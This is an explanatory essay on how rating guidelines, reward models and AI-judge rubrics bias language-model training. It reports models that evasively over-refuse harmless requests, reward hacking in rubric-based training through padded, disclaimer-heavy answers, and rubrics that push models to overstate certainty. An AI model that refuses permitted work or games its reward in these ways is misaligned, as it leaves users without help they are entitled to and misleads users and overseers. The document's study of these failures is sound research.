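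A second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), reported that the assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions, and that one objectionable message could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributed this more directly to the ratings than the first had, saying that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

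They suggest two reasons why the workers did so. The main text says that Anthropic had simply asked for the more harmless response. A footnote adds that asking for the more *harmful* response may also have been a cause. The first paper describes choosing the more harmful response as the standard procedure, and mentions choosing the least harmful one only as an early variant that confused some workers. Under either wording, harm was the only criterion, so a rater who followed the instructions had no reason to mark an evasive answer down.

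The raters applied Anthropic's standard correctly, because "I can't answer that" is harmless. Their ratings were biased only relative to a broader standard that included being open about the reasons for a refusal. The researchers acknowledged that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts.

### A new instruction for the final test

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmlessness with ratings from an AI judge that followed 16 short principles. The researchers compared the resulting models with models trained on human ratings, either of helpfulness alone or of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and chose between their answers. The researchers now also instructed them to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless.

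In the first paper, the model trained on both kinds of ratings was far ahead of the helpful-only model on harmlessness, but its lead was much smaller in the new tests. In a figure caption, the researchers attribute this change to the new instruction, though in a footnote they say only that they "suspect" it.

A hypothetical example shows that the explanation is plausible. Suppose the helpful-only model gives a harmful answer in 40% of comparisons and loses all of them. In the other 60%, both answers are harmless, but the other model's answer is evasive. Raters who consider only harm split evenly on these, so the evasive model wins 40% + 30% = 70% of all comparisons. Raters who also penalize evasiveness might choose its answer in only a fifth of them, so it wins 40% + 12% = 52%. Anthropic reports such results as Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess, on which a win rate of $w$ corresponds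 to a lead of

$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

points. The lead falls from 147 points to 14, although neither model has changed.

Oddly, in the new tests, the harmlessness score of the model trained on both kinds of ratings started to fall late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the old ratings had trained the model to be more and more evasive, and that the new raters penalized it for this.

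The evidence that the new instruction changed the test scores is strong. The instruction would explain both the smaller lead and the late decline, and it can't have worked by changing the models, because all the human harmlessness ratings used in training predated it. But Anthropic did not assign raters to the old or new instruction at random, and other things changed too. The earlier raters came mainly from Mechanical Turk and the freelance marketplace Upwork, while the new ones came from the company Surge AI. The new raters could explain the decline if they disliked evasive answers regardless of their instructions. The underlying language models had also improved, and RLHF began from a different version of them, but better language models don't easily explain why a model's score fell during its own training.

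It is harder to show that the old instruction made the model evasive. Anthropic would have needed to train a model on human ratings made under the new instruction, but all its human harmlessness ratings were made under the old one. The researchers found that the models trained with the AI judge were "virtually never evasive", but the instruction was not the only difference. These models had first been trained to imitate answers that another model had revised to be less harmful, and those answers were already rarely evasive. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign raters to instructions with or without the sentence about evasiveness and train a model on each set of ratings.

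The new instruction also favoured Anthropic's new models, which the company had designed to explain their refusals. Raters who didn't mind evasive answers might have seen less improvement. When the same people set the training goal and write the test instructions, a good result partly reflects the match between the two.

### What happens when guidelines leave a gap

Anthropic's instructions didn't ask for evasive answers, but they didn't count evasiveness as a fault either. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar problem. After RLHF, the company's models could still give advice on committing crimes, but they could also refuse innocuous requests or hedge excessively. According to the report, both problems can arise when the instructions to raters were "underspecified".

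Such a gap causes a shared bias only if most raters fill it the same way. For example, raters who are unsure whether a question about tobacco counts as harmful may all approve a refusal, because they expect a reviewer to object less to caution than to carelessness. The ratings would then favour refusals even though the guidelines don't.

OpenAI's statement is a developer's diagnosis, not the result of an experiment, but the company's remedy was consistent with it. OpenAI added an AI judge that classified answers under a detailed rubric written by people. The report gives an example with four classes:

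- a refusal in the desired style;
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one;
- an answer with disallowed content;
- a safe answer that is not a refusal.

Training then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests in the desired style and for not refusing requests known to be safe. So the rubric distinguished good refusals from evasive ones, which Anthropic's first instructions had not done.

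One of OpenAI's examples suggests that a rubric can reduce evasion without reducing caveats. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. A later version listed four options, but opened by saying it could not endorse smoking and closed with advice to quit. The four classes would not have discouraged these warnings, because a safe answer with two unnecessary warnings is still safe and still not a refusal. This is only one example, and OpenAI notes that the model's replies vary.

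GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. These figures reflect all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, so they don't show how much the rubric contributed.

A year earlier, when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI were considering whether to teach models to refuse some requests, they warned that the models might over-generalize and refuse innocuous ones. They also pointed out that the right amount of refusal depends on the application. A single set of guidelines handles this poorly, because a children's tutor and a tool for toxicologists should refuse different things.

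### Raters and reward models penalize uncertainty

If guidelines had taught models to express uncertainty, raters and reward models should favour uncertain answers. Most of the evidence points the other way.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities. The answers were plain ("It's Nouakchott"), strengthened ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") or weakened ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"), and used 30 common phrases of these kinds. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting reward scores into preferences, the 5.89 gap between plain and weakened answers means that a rater would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time.

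OpenAssistant's reward model was trained on data from elsewhere: WebGPT comparisons, ratings of summaries, a synthetic dataset, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Its scores are therefore not evidence about OpenAssistant's own guidelines.

In those datasets, the bias against uncertainty was far weaker. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so about 47% of the texts with a weakener were chosen, where 50% would show no bias. For strengtheners, the figure was 48%, so raters didn't favour emphatic confidence either. As with length in WebGPT, a slight tendency in the ratings was much stronger in the reward model. The test may also have exaggerated the penalty, because doubt about a simple fact like a country's capital is rarely helpful.

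Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. The versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. For Llama 2, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the RLHF versions had also learned from example answers.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows a related change in the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers on a multiple-choice test. These probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right before the final stages of training, but the match was considerably worse afterwards. Probabilities inside a model are not the same as doubts expressed in words, and those stages again included more than ratings.

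A model that expresses no doubt can mislead users even if it never claims to be certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to difficult trivia questions. The participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was a plain statement, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

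A penalty on uncertainty isn't necessarily a fault, because a direct correct answer is better than a hesitant one. *One Bias After Another* therefore tested reward models against a ranking that takes correctness into account. From best to worst, the order should be:

1. correct and direct;
2. correct but uncertain;
3. wrong but uncertain;
4. wrong and direct.

The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and scored them with five reward models. All five preferred direct wrong answers to uncertain wrong ones, which reverses the last two places in the ranking. When only the correct answer included this phrase, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. One of the five was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but the others were more recent and included the leading model on a standard benchmark,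 so the penalty is not limited to one older model.

Anthropic's reward model had the same weakness in 2022, although the company had told raters to reward honest answers. In a set of test comparisons, Bai and colleagues found three where the model was confidently wrong, and in all three it scored a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other was a fluent account of the Electoral College that gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer, so it may have been unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Still, raters who don't check facts can easily reward a fluent mistake, even when they've been told to reward honesty.

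### Why Anthropic's data seems to teach opposite lessons

Anthropic's researchers say that their raters rewarded evasive answers. But when Movva and colleagues analysed which features of answers predicted raters' choices, they found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate in Anthropic's data by 14 percentage points. Engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered the win rate by the same amount.

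Both could be true if raters rewarded evasion on the harmlessness task and penalized it on the helpfulness task. The dataset that Bai and colleagues describe has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, so an average over all of them mostly reflects helpfulness. Suppose deflecting answers were equally common in both parts, and that deflecting lowered the win rate by 28 points for helpfulness but raised it by 24 for harmlessness. The overall effect would be

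$$0.73 \times (-28) + 0.27 \times 24 \approx -14$$

points. The 28 and 24 are hypothetical, but they show how a pooled figure could hide a strong reward for evasion.

Reward models trained on the two parts separately do learn conflicting lessons. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained on only one part performed much worse than chance on the other. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the split with 54 small reward models, trained on helpfulness ratings, harmlessness ratings or both. They then tested whether the models preferred refusals to dangerous requests and real answers to safe ones. The models trained only on harmlessness ratings chose correctly at these rates:

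| Test | Dangerous requests (should refuse) | Safe requests (should answer) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Another safety test | 97.4% | 11.6% |

A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so these models came close to always preferring refusals. Models trained only on helpfulness ratings did better on the safe requests in both tests.

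For refusals, the apparent conflict largely disappears once the data is split. This doesn't prove that the instructions caused the difference, because the requests differed too. Raters on the harmlessness task were trying to provoke harmful answers, so the ratings covered few safe requests. A reward model trained only on such conversations might not learn when to answer, even if the raters' instructions were perfect.

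Ratings made without guidelines can have the opposite fault. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points on LMArena, where visitors vote as they please. The winning answer was often unsafe. A reward model trained on these votes chose correctly on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels of 1,000 comparisons in which voters had rejected a refusal, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Raters don't favour refusals by default, which makes it more likely that the harmlessness task made Anthropic's models evasive.

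Anthropic's old instructions may still be influencing new models. According to Tanwar and Atanasova, people were downloading the dataset more than 28,000 times a month as of October 2026, and developers had used it to train more than 500 public reward models. Anyone who uses only the harmlessness part may end up with a model that prefers refusals even when the request is safe, without having read the instructions behind the data.

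Splitting the data does not show how raters treated expressions of uncertainty. The feature that Movva and colleagues measured combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting, so the 14 points could come from either. Zhou and colleagues pooled Anthropic's ratings with three other datasets, so their figures can't show whether raters penalized uncertainty on both of Anthropic's tasks.

The penalty is too widespread to come from one company's guidelines, however. In votes from Reddit, where users follow no rating guidelines, definitive, unqualified answers had an 8-point higher win rate. People do not always prefer certainty, though. Raters in the PRISM dataset disliked answers that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14 points), but they also disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8). Overall, raters seem to have a mild dislike of uncertainty before they read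 any guidelines, and instructions to be honest have not overcome it.

The evidence is weakest for caveats. OpenAssistant's guidelines explicitly reward them, and OpenAI blamed vague instructions for excessive hedging, but neither the guidelines nor OpenAI's explanation shows how much a particular rule changed a model's behaviour. None of the figures above distinguishes cautionary advice, such as "talk to a doctor first", from expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure".

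### A rubric that discourages hedging

Guidelines can also increase the penalty for uncertainty. The technical report for *Kimi K2* (2025), a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes the rubric that an AI judge used during the model's training. The rubric favours short answers without unnecessary detail, and a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. It also prohibits opening compliments such as "Good question!" and any sentence that explains why the response is good.

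Moonshot's researchers warn that the rubric may favour answers that seem confident and assertive, even on ambiguous or subjective matters. They say this is because the rules prohibit disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the rubric rewards decisive answers to requests for a recommendation or explanation. The model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. The researchers call this a potential side effect and do not say how often it happens.

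Neither of the two prohibitions printed in the report mentions disclaimers or hedging, although the researchers say the rules forbid both. The full rubric may have contained other rules, or the AI judge may have interpreted the ban on self-justification as a ban on any comment about the answer's quality. In the second case, "I might be wrong" would lose marks under a rule meant to stop a model from praising itself.

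On the painkiller question, Moonshot's rubric would probably favour the one-sentence answer, while OpenAssistant's rule on warnings favours the four-paragraph one. Neither makes confidence depend on accuracy. Banning "I might be wrong" removes the phrase from probably wrong and probably right answers alike, and rewarding it would add it to both. A rater has to know whether an answer is correct to reward doubt only where it is justified.

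## What happens when an AI judge scores answers against a written rubric during training?

Kimi K2's rubric is part of a newer training method in which an AI judge scores each new answer against a rubric, without a reward model. Developers had already trained models without a reward model in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Rubrics extend the method to medical advice and other open-ended questions.

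Rubric-based training makes shared errors easier to study. The reward depends on the rubric, the judge, and the formula that adds up the scores for each criterion. Researchers can change one of these while keeping the others fixed.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In most of these systems, each prompt has its own rubric. The judge gives the usual 1 or 0 on every criterion, and the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns:

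$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the verdict. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault.

During training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that earn more than the group's average reward. A criterion that every answer in the group meets, or that every answer fails, therefore has no effect on what the model learns.

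Suppose the painkiller question has the invented rubric below. Answer A is the single sentence, and answer B is the four-paragraph version, which makes one false statement about side effects.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that most adults can take the two together | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to keep to the dose on each packet | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Names at least three side effects | 3 | No | Yes |
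| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains no false statement | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Share of weight earned** | 15 | **67%** | **87%** |

The first four criteria give credit for something the answer contains (presence-based), and the last checks that the answer is free of a fault (absence-based). Answer B wins because it gains 5 points for its extra material and loses only 2 for the false statement. Adding a second false statement or repeating a paragraph would not lower its score any further.

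Real rubrics can be much longer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints one with 16 criteria for a one-line question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. To earn full marks, an answer has to contain the exact phrase "ligament laxity", use each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice, include a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and give a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two other criteria require it to be brief and keep to the age range.

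That rubric comes from RubricHub, a public collection that language models helped to write. Its medical rubrics average about 30 criteria. A judge uses a different rubric for every prompt, but if all the rubrics reward the same habits, their errors still bias the scores in the same direction.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, examines what a model learns from these rubrics. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to encourage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub. Their AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 92% of individual verdicts.

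Those three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. When given the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On 432 of the 500 prompts, a majority of the judges agreed on a winner in each comparison. Adding the rubric changed the winner from the untrained model to the trained one on 304 of these prompts, and from the trained model to the untrained one on only 8.

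Without the rubrics, the judges also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

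The judges and the answers stay the same and only the instructions change, so the comparison isolates the effect of the instructions on the verdict. A judge's bias toward some style of answer can't explain the reversal, because it would be present both times. The training judge's mistakes can't explain it either. If the model had only learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, the stronger judges should have rejected its answers when they applied the same rubric, but they preferred them. Adding more judges with the same rubric wouldn't have helped, just as adding more raters can't remove an error in their shared guidelines.

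However, the judges without rubrics still had instructions. Their prompt listed the five qualities in the table, emphasized factual correctness, and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares instructions that reward coverage with instructions that warn against padding and mistakes. It can't show which are closer to the target, and no doctors compared the two sets of answers.

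The wording of such a prompt can greatly change the result. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained several models on the same medical rubrics with modified rewards and compared each with the untrained model. One of the trained models won 20.7% of comparisons when the judge had Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and 88.6% when it had a different set. The researchers didn't try the second set on a model trained with the ordinary rubric reward, so the 78.4% might have been much lower under other instructions.

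Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting. The four settings combined a strong or weak judge with medicine or science, and the overall score fell in all of them. The fall was smallest in science with the strong judge, at 0.31 points. When they tested the medical model on HealthBench prompts, the overall score fell by only 0.24. A simple explanation is that the model padded its answers less on these prompts, where the answers grew 1.7-fold. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics have a better balance of criteria, but that can't explain the smaller fall, since neither the training nor the scoring used those rubrics.

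*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better evidence that the reversal in medicine was not a fluke of one run or prompt. Its researchers trained three models in each of four fields, starting from the small open model Qwen3-4B, and had two AI judges compare them with the original without using a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. In creative and other writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. So rubric-based training doesn't always make answers worse, and medicine may be an unusually bad case.

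After training, the medical models also did worse on the HealthBench criteria that practising clinicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge gave the untrained model 54.1 on these criteria and the trained models 26.0, although the trained models scored higher on HealthBench's other, prompt-specific criteria. In response to "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

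### Do rubrics ask for too much and forbid too little?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rubrics' lopsided weighting, with 90.2% of the weight on presence-based criteria and only 8.6% on absence-based ones. They argue that it is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but much harder to list every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

The model learned to do what the rubrics rewarded. Its answers went from meeting 27.6% of the presence-based criteria, by weight, to 42.5%, while the figure for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria that reward safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. This is more direct evidence about caveats than the research on hedging provides, because the criteria rewarded disclaimers and the trained model supplied them. The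 judges without a rubric did not find the answers any safer. However, no model trained without those criteria was available for comparison, and longer answers may include more disclaimers even without such criteria.

The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is only a correlation. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect barely correlated with meeting these criteria. The answers probably contained more mistakes because they made more claims, not because the model had become less accurate.

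If having too few absence-based criteria were the whole problem, adding more should solve it. Ryu and colleagues tried this with the same small model and RubricHub's medical prompts. In one version, they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. In another, they raised the weights of the existing absence-based criteria. Before training, the model's answers averaged 2,432 characters.

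| Reward | Wins against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Absence-based criteria weighted more heavily | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The first two changes to the standard rubric barely helped, probably because the judge gives one verdict on "every part is necessary" for the whole answer. Once an answer has failed this criterion, more padding brings no further penalty, and if every answer in the group fails, the criterion has no effect on training.

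The last row is the researchers' own method, which they call FORK. An AI judge splits the answer into sentences and works out its precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and needed to meet the rubric. The reward is then the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and the usual rubric score $R$:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. In the painkiller example, answer A has a precision of 1 and a rubric score of 0.67, so its reward is 0.80. If only 8 of answer B's 20 sentences are correct and necessary, its precision is 0.4, and its reward falls from 0.87 to 0.55. Each sentence of padding reduces the reward further.

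FORK addresses a flaw in the rubric and its formula, since even a perfectly accurate judge would over-reward padding under the standard reward. The final comparison somewhat favours FORK, because its instructions list the same qualities that FORK rewards. But FORK also won 84.8% of comparisons under the other set of instructions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to summing scores on separate criteria, which lets minor criteria make up for an essential one. To show this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the standard reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

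Their solution is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give an answer a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose one group in the painkiller rubric contains the two statements of advice and "contains no false statement", and another contains the side effects and the advice to see a doctor. Answer A still gets 10 of the 15 points, but answer B gets no points for the first group and only 5 in total.

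When the researchers grouped the original medical criteria without changing a word, the score on the clinicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Their full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions that void it, reached 36.8. Making answers 42% shorter without regrouping the criteria left the score at 27.1, so length alone does not explain the low score. The scoring formula clearly matters, but even the full method recovered less than 40% of the drop from 54.1 to 26.0. Something else in the rubrics, perhaps the missing prohibitions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, may account for part of the rest. Points from different groups also still add up, so a model can still gain by saying more.

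### When the judge makes the mistake

Even a good rubric fails if the judge misapplies it. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and weaker judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share of these verdicts that all three stronger models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

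The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required point, or made a related point instead. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so AI judges may share these weaknesses.

The researchers also found a way to tell when a weak judge has stopped being useful. They let the model see the rubric while it writes, then measure how probable those answers would be if it couldn't see the rubric. As training succeeds, the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this trend stalled or reversed around when the stronger models' scores peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. The check can't reveal a bad rubric, because it only measures how close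 the model has come to following the one it has.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges notice missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

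### Rubric Dropout and MetaRubric

Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all the answers in a group against the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list to look well organized, because that criterion may be missing from the rubric at the next step.

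The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger judge score them on new prompts with new rubrics. Late in training, the largest model scored 28.2% on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, when trained on all the criteria and 30.1% when trained with about half of them dropped. On ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, its scores were 50.4% and 57.4%. The middle-sized model gained the most on HealthBench-Hard, 3.0 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the largest model slightly worse than dropping none.

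Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Nearly every setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

These gains mostly concern faults in the judge. With dropout, the training judge gave less credit that the stronger judge rejected: for the largest model, the share of such verdicts on HealthBench-Hard fell from 40.4% to 37.2%. But random removal can't correct a lopsided rubric. If each criterion stays with probability $1-f$, the expected difference in points between two answers is

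$$\mathbb{E}[\text{difference}] = (1-f) \times \text{difference under the full rubric}$$

In the painkiller example, answer B leads by 3 points under the full rubric and by an average of 1.5 points when half the criteria are missing. Any habit that the full rubric rewards still raises the score on average when criteria are missing. The stronger judge also used rubrics to score answers, so the results can't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

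MetaRubric changes both the judge's task and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. The system also gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the model often fails, and it rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". It reduces the reward by up to half if an answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded.

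Fan and Yoon compared this with ordinary rubric-based training in three small models. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with fixed answers, rose by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points. Scores on HealthBench-Hard rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The PubMedQA result is especially useful because its scores don't depend on an AI judge, but each setting again had only one training run.

Most of MetaRubric's design targets mistaken verdicts, including those that vague wording can cause. Yet in one of the models, removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by only 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. But a new model trained on the finished rubric scored 9.0, below both the full method (13.0) and ordinary training on the original rubric (10.6). The gain seems to depend on adjusting the rubric as the model's mistakes change.

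The rewriting is deliberately limited to versions that keep the original requirement. It can clarify a demand for three side effects, but it can't remove that demand if the user didn't need them. Only the penalty for irrelevant, incoherent or padded answers addresses that problem, and the researchers used it in every test, so its contribution is unknown.

MetaRubric accepts a rewritten criterion only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on a held-out set of answers. Checks like this are not a complete safeguard. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that rubric edits that pass benchmark checks can still shift both a judge's preferences elsewhere and the behaviour of a model trained on its labels.

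## What goes wrong when guidelines are revised partway through collection?

A developer who edits the rubric for an AI judge can rerun the judge on every answer. Human ratings cost far more to repeat, so a developer who revises guidelines for people has good reason to keep the old ratings. The dataset then mixes ratings made under two versions of the guidelines. Each version biases its raters in a common direction, but the two directions may differ, and a preference pair doesn't record which version the rater was following.

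### Why guidelines change

Some revisions fill gaps in the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues report that they amended InstructGPT's instructions when these proved confusing or inconsistent, and as they better understood what they wanted to measure. Their answers to raters' questions in the shared chat room may have had the same effect, since an answer about one edge case can change how everyone judges similar cases from then on, even though the written instructions stay the same.

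Other revisions follow a change of policy. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that OpenAI's safety ratings can go out of date as models become more capable and people use them differently. They also describe a gap in the guidelines that became visible only in the ratings. When ranking answers to requests about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such a problem often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

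Guidelines also change because people find out what they want by judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's outputs. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and wrote criteria for the checks.

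Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

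Sticking to the original criteria doesn't solve the problem. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Labels like these look reliable but no longer match the rater's judgment.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time. They compare the participants to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes are common, and to courts, where new cases keep testing old standards. The evidence is limited, since each participant had at most 40 minutes and few chances to repeat the process. The participants also wrote the criteria they applied, whereas contractors can't rewrite a developer's guidelines, though they can reinterpret them without saying so.

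*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern and asks whether such changes are genuine or just reactions to the outputs people happened to see. If the two participants realized they had never needed a strict rule about proper nouns, the looser rule is better for judging any model. But if they had merely got used to this model's mistakes, they lowered the standard to fit the model, and a developer who wrote the looser rule into the guidelines would train the next model to that lower standard.

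### Which changes cancel out

The damage from a revision depends on what it changes. Suppose new guidelines make raters stricter, so that every score falls by 0.4. Two answers about painkillers that would have scored 3.2 and 3.0 under the old guidelines now score 2.8 and 2.6. The first still leads by 0.2, so the change in strictness cancels when the two are compared, as does any error that is the same for every answer.

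The change doesn't cancel if the two scores come from different batches. If one rater scored answer B before the revision and another scored answer A after it, B gets 3.0 and A gets 2.8, so the worse answer scores higher. The revision also affects cut-offs. A developer who keeps only answers that score at least 3 would keep both of these under the old version and neither under the new one. Even within a pair, severity may not cancel at the bottom of the scale. If 1 is the lowest score, strict raters may give a 1 to both a poor answer and a terrible one, which hides the difference between them.

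A revision that changes how much raters value length or caution is more harmful, because the extra credit goes to one answer in the pair and not to the other. Suppose the log-odds that a rater prefers the longer of two answers are

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \Delta q + w_v\,\Delta\ell$$

where $\Delta q$ is the longer answer's lead in quality, $\Delta\ell$ is how many standard deviations longer it is, and $w_v$ is the weight that raters give to length under version $v$ of the guidelines. A change in $w_v$ alters the outcome of pairs, and it alters absolute scores too.

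Now suppose that 60% of the pairs come from an old version that stresses completeness and gives length a weight of +0.4. The other 40% come from a revised version that warns against padding, with a weight of −0.2. A reward model that learns a single weight from all the pairs will settle near the average:

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.2) = 0.16$$

The table applies this to pairs of equally good answers that differ in length by one standard deviation. The last column uses the earlier calculation of how much RLHF shifts answer length, with a penalty weight of 0.2 and a starting average of 200 words.

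| Ratings used | Length weight | Longer answer wins | Average length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version only | +0.4 | 60% | 360 words |
| New version only | −0.2 | 45% | 120 words |
| Both together | +0.16 | 54% | 264 words |

In the last row, the trained model still writes longer answers than it did before training, even though the developer revised the guidelines to discourage padding and no version called for longer answers. The word counts are again illustrative.

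Collecting more ratings under the new version reduces the influence of the old ones only slowly. If a share $s$ of the pairs is old, the pooled weight on length is about $0.6s - 0.2$, which reaches zero when a third of the pairs are old. A developer with 60,000 old pairs would need 120,000 new ones to bring the weight to zero and 660,000 to bring it down to −0.15. Discarding the old pairs removes their influence at once, but it also loses 60,000 judgments about accuracy, which the revision may not have affected.

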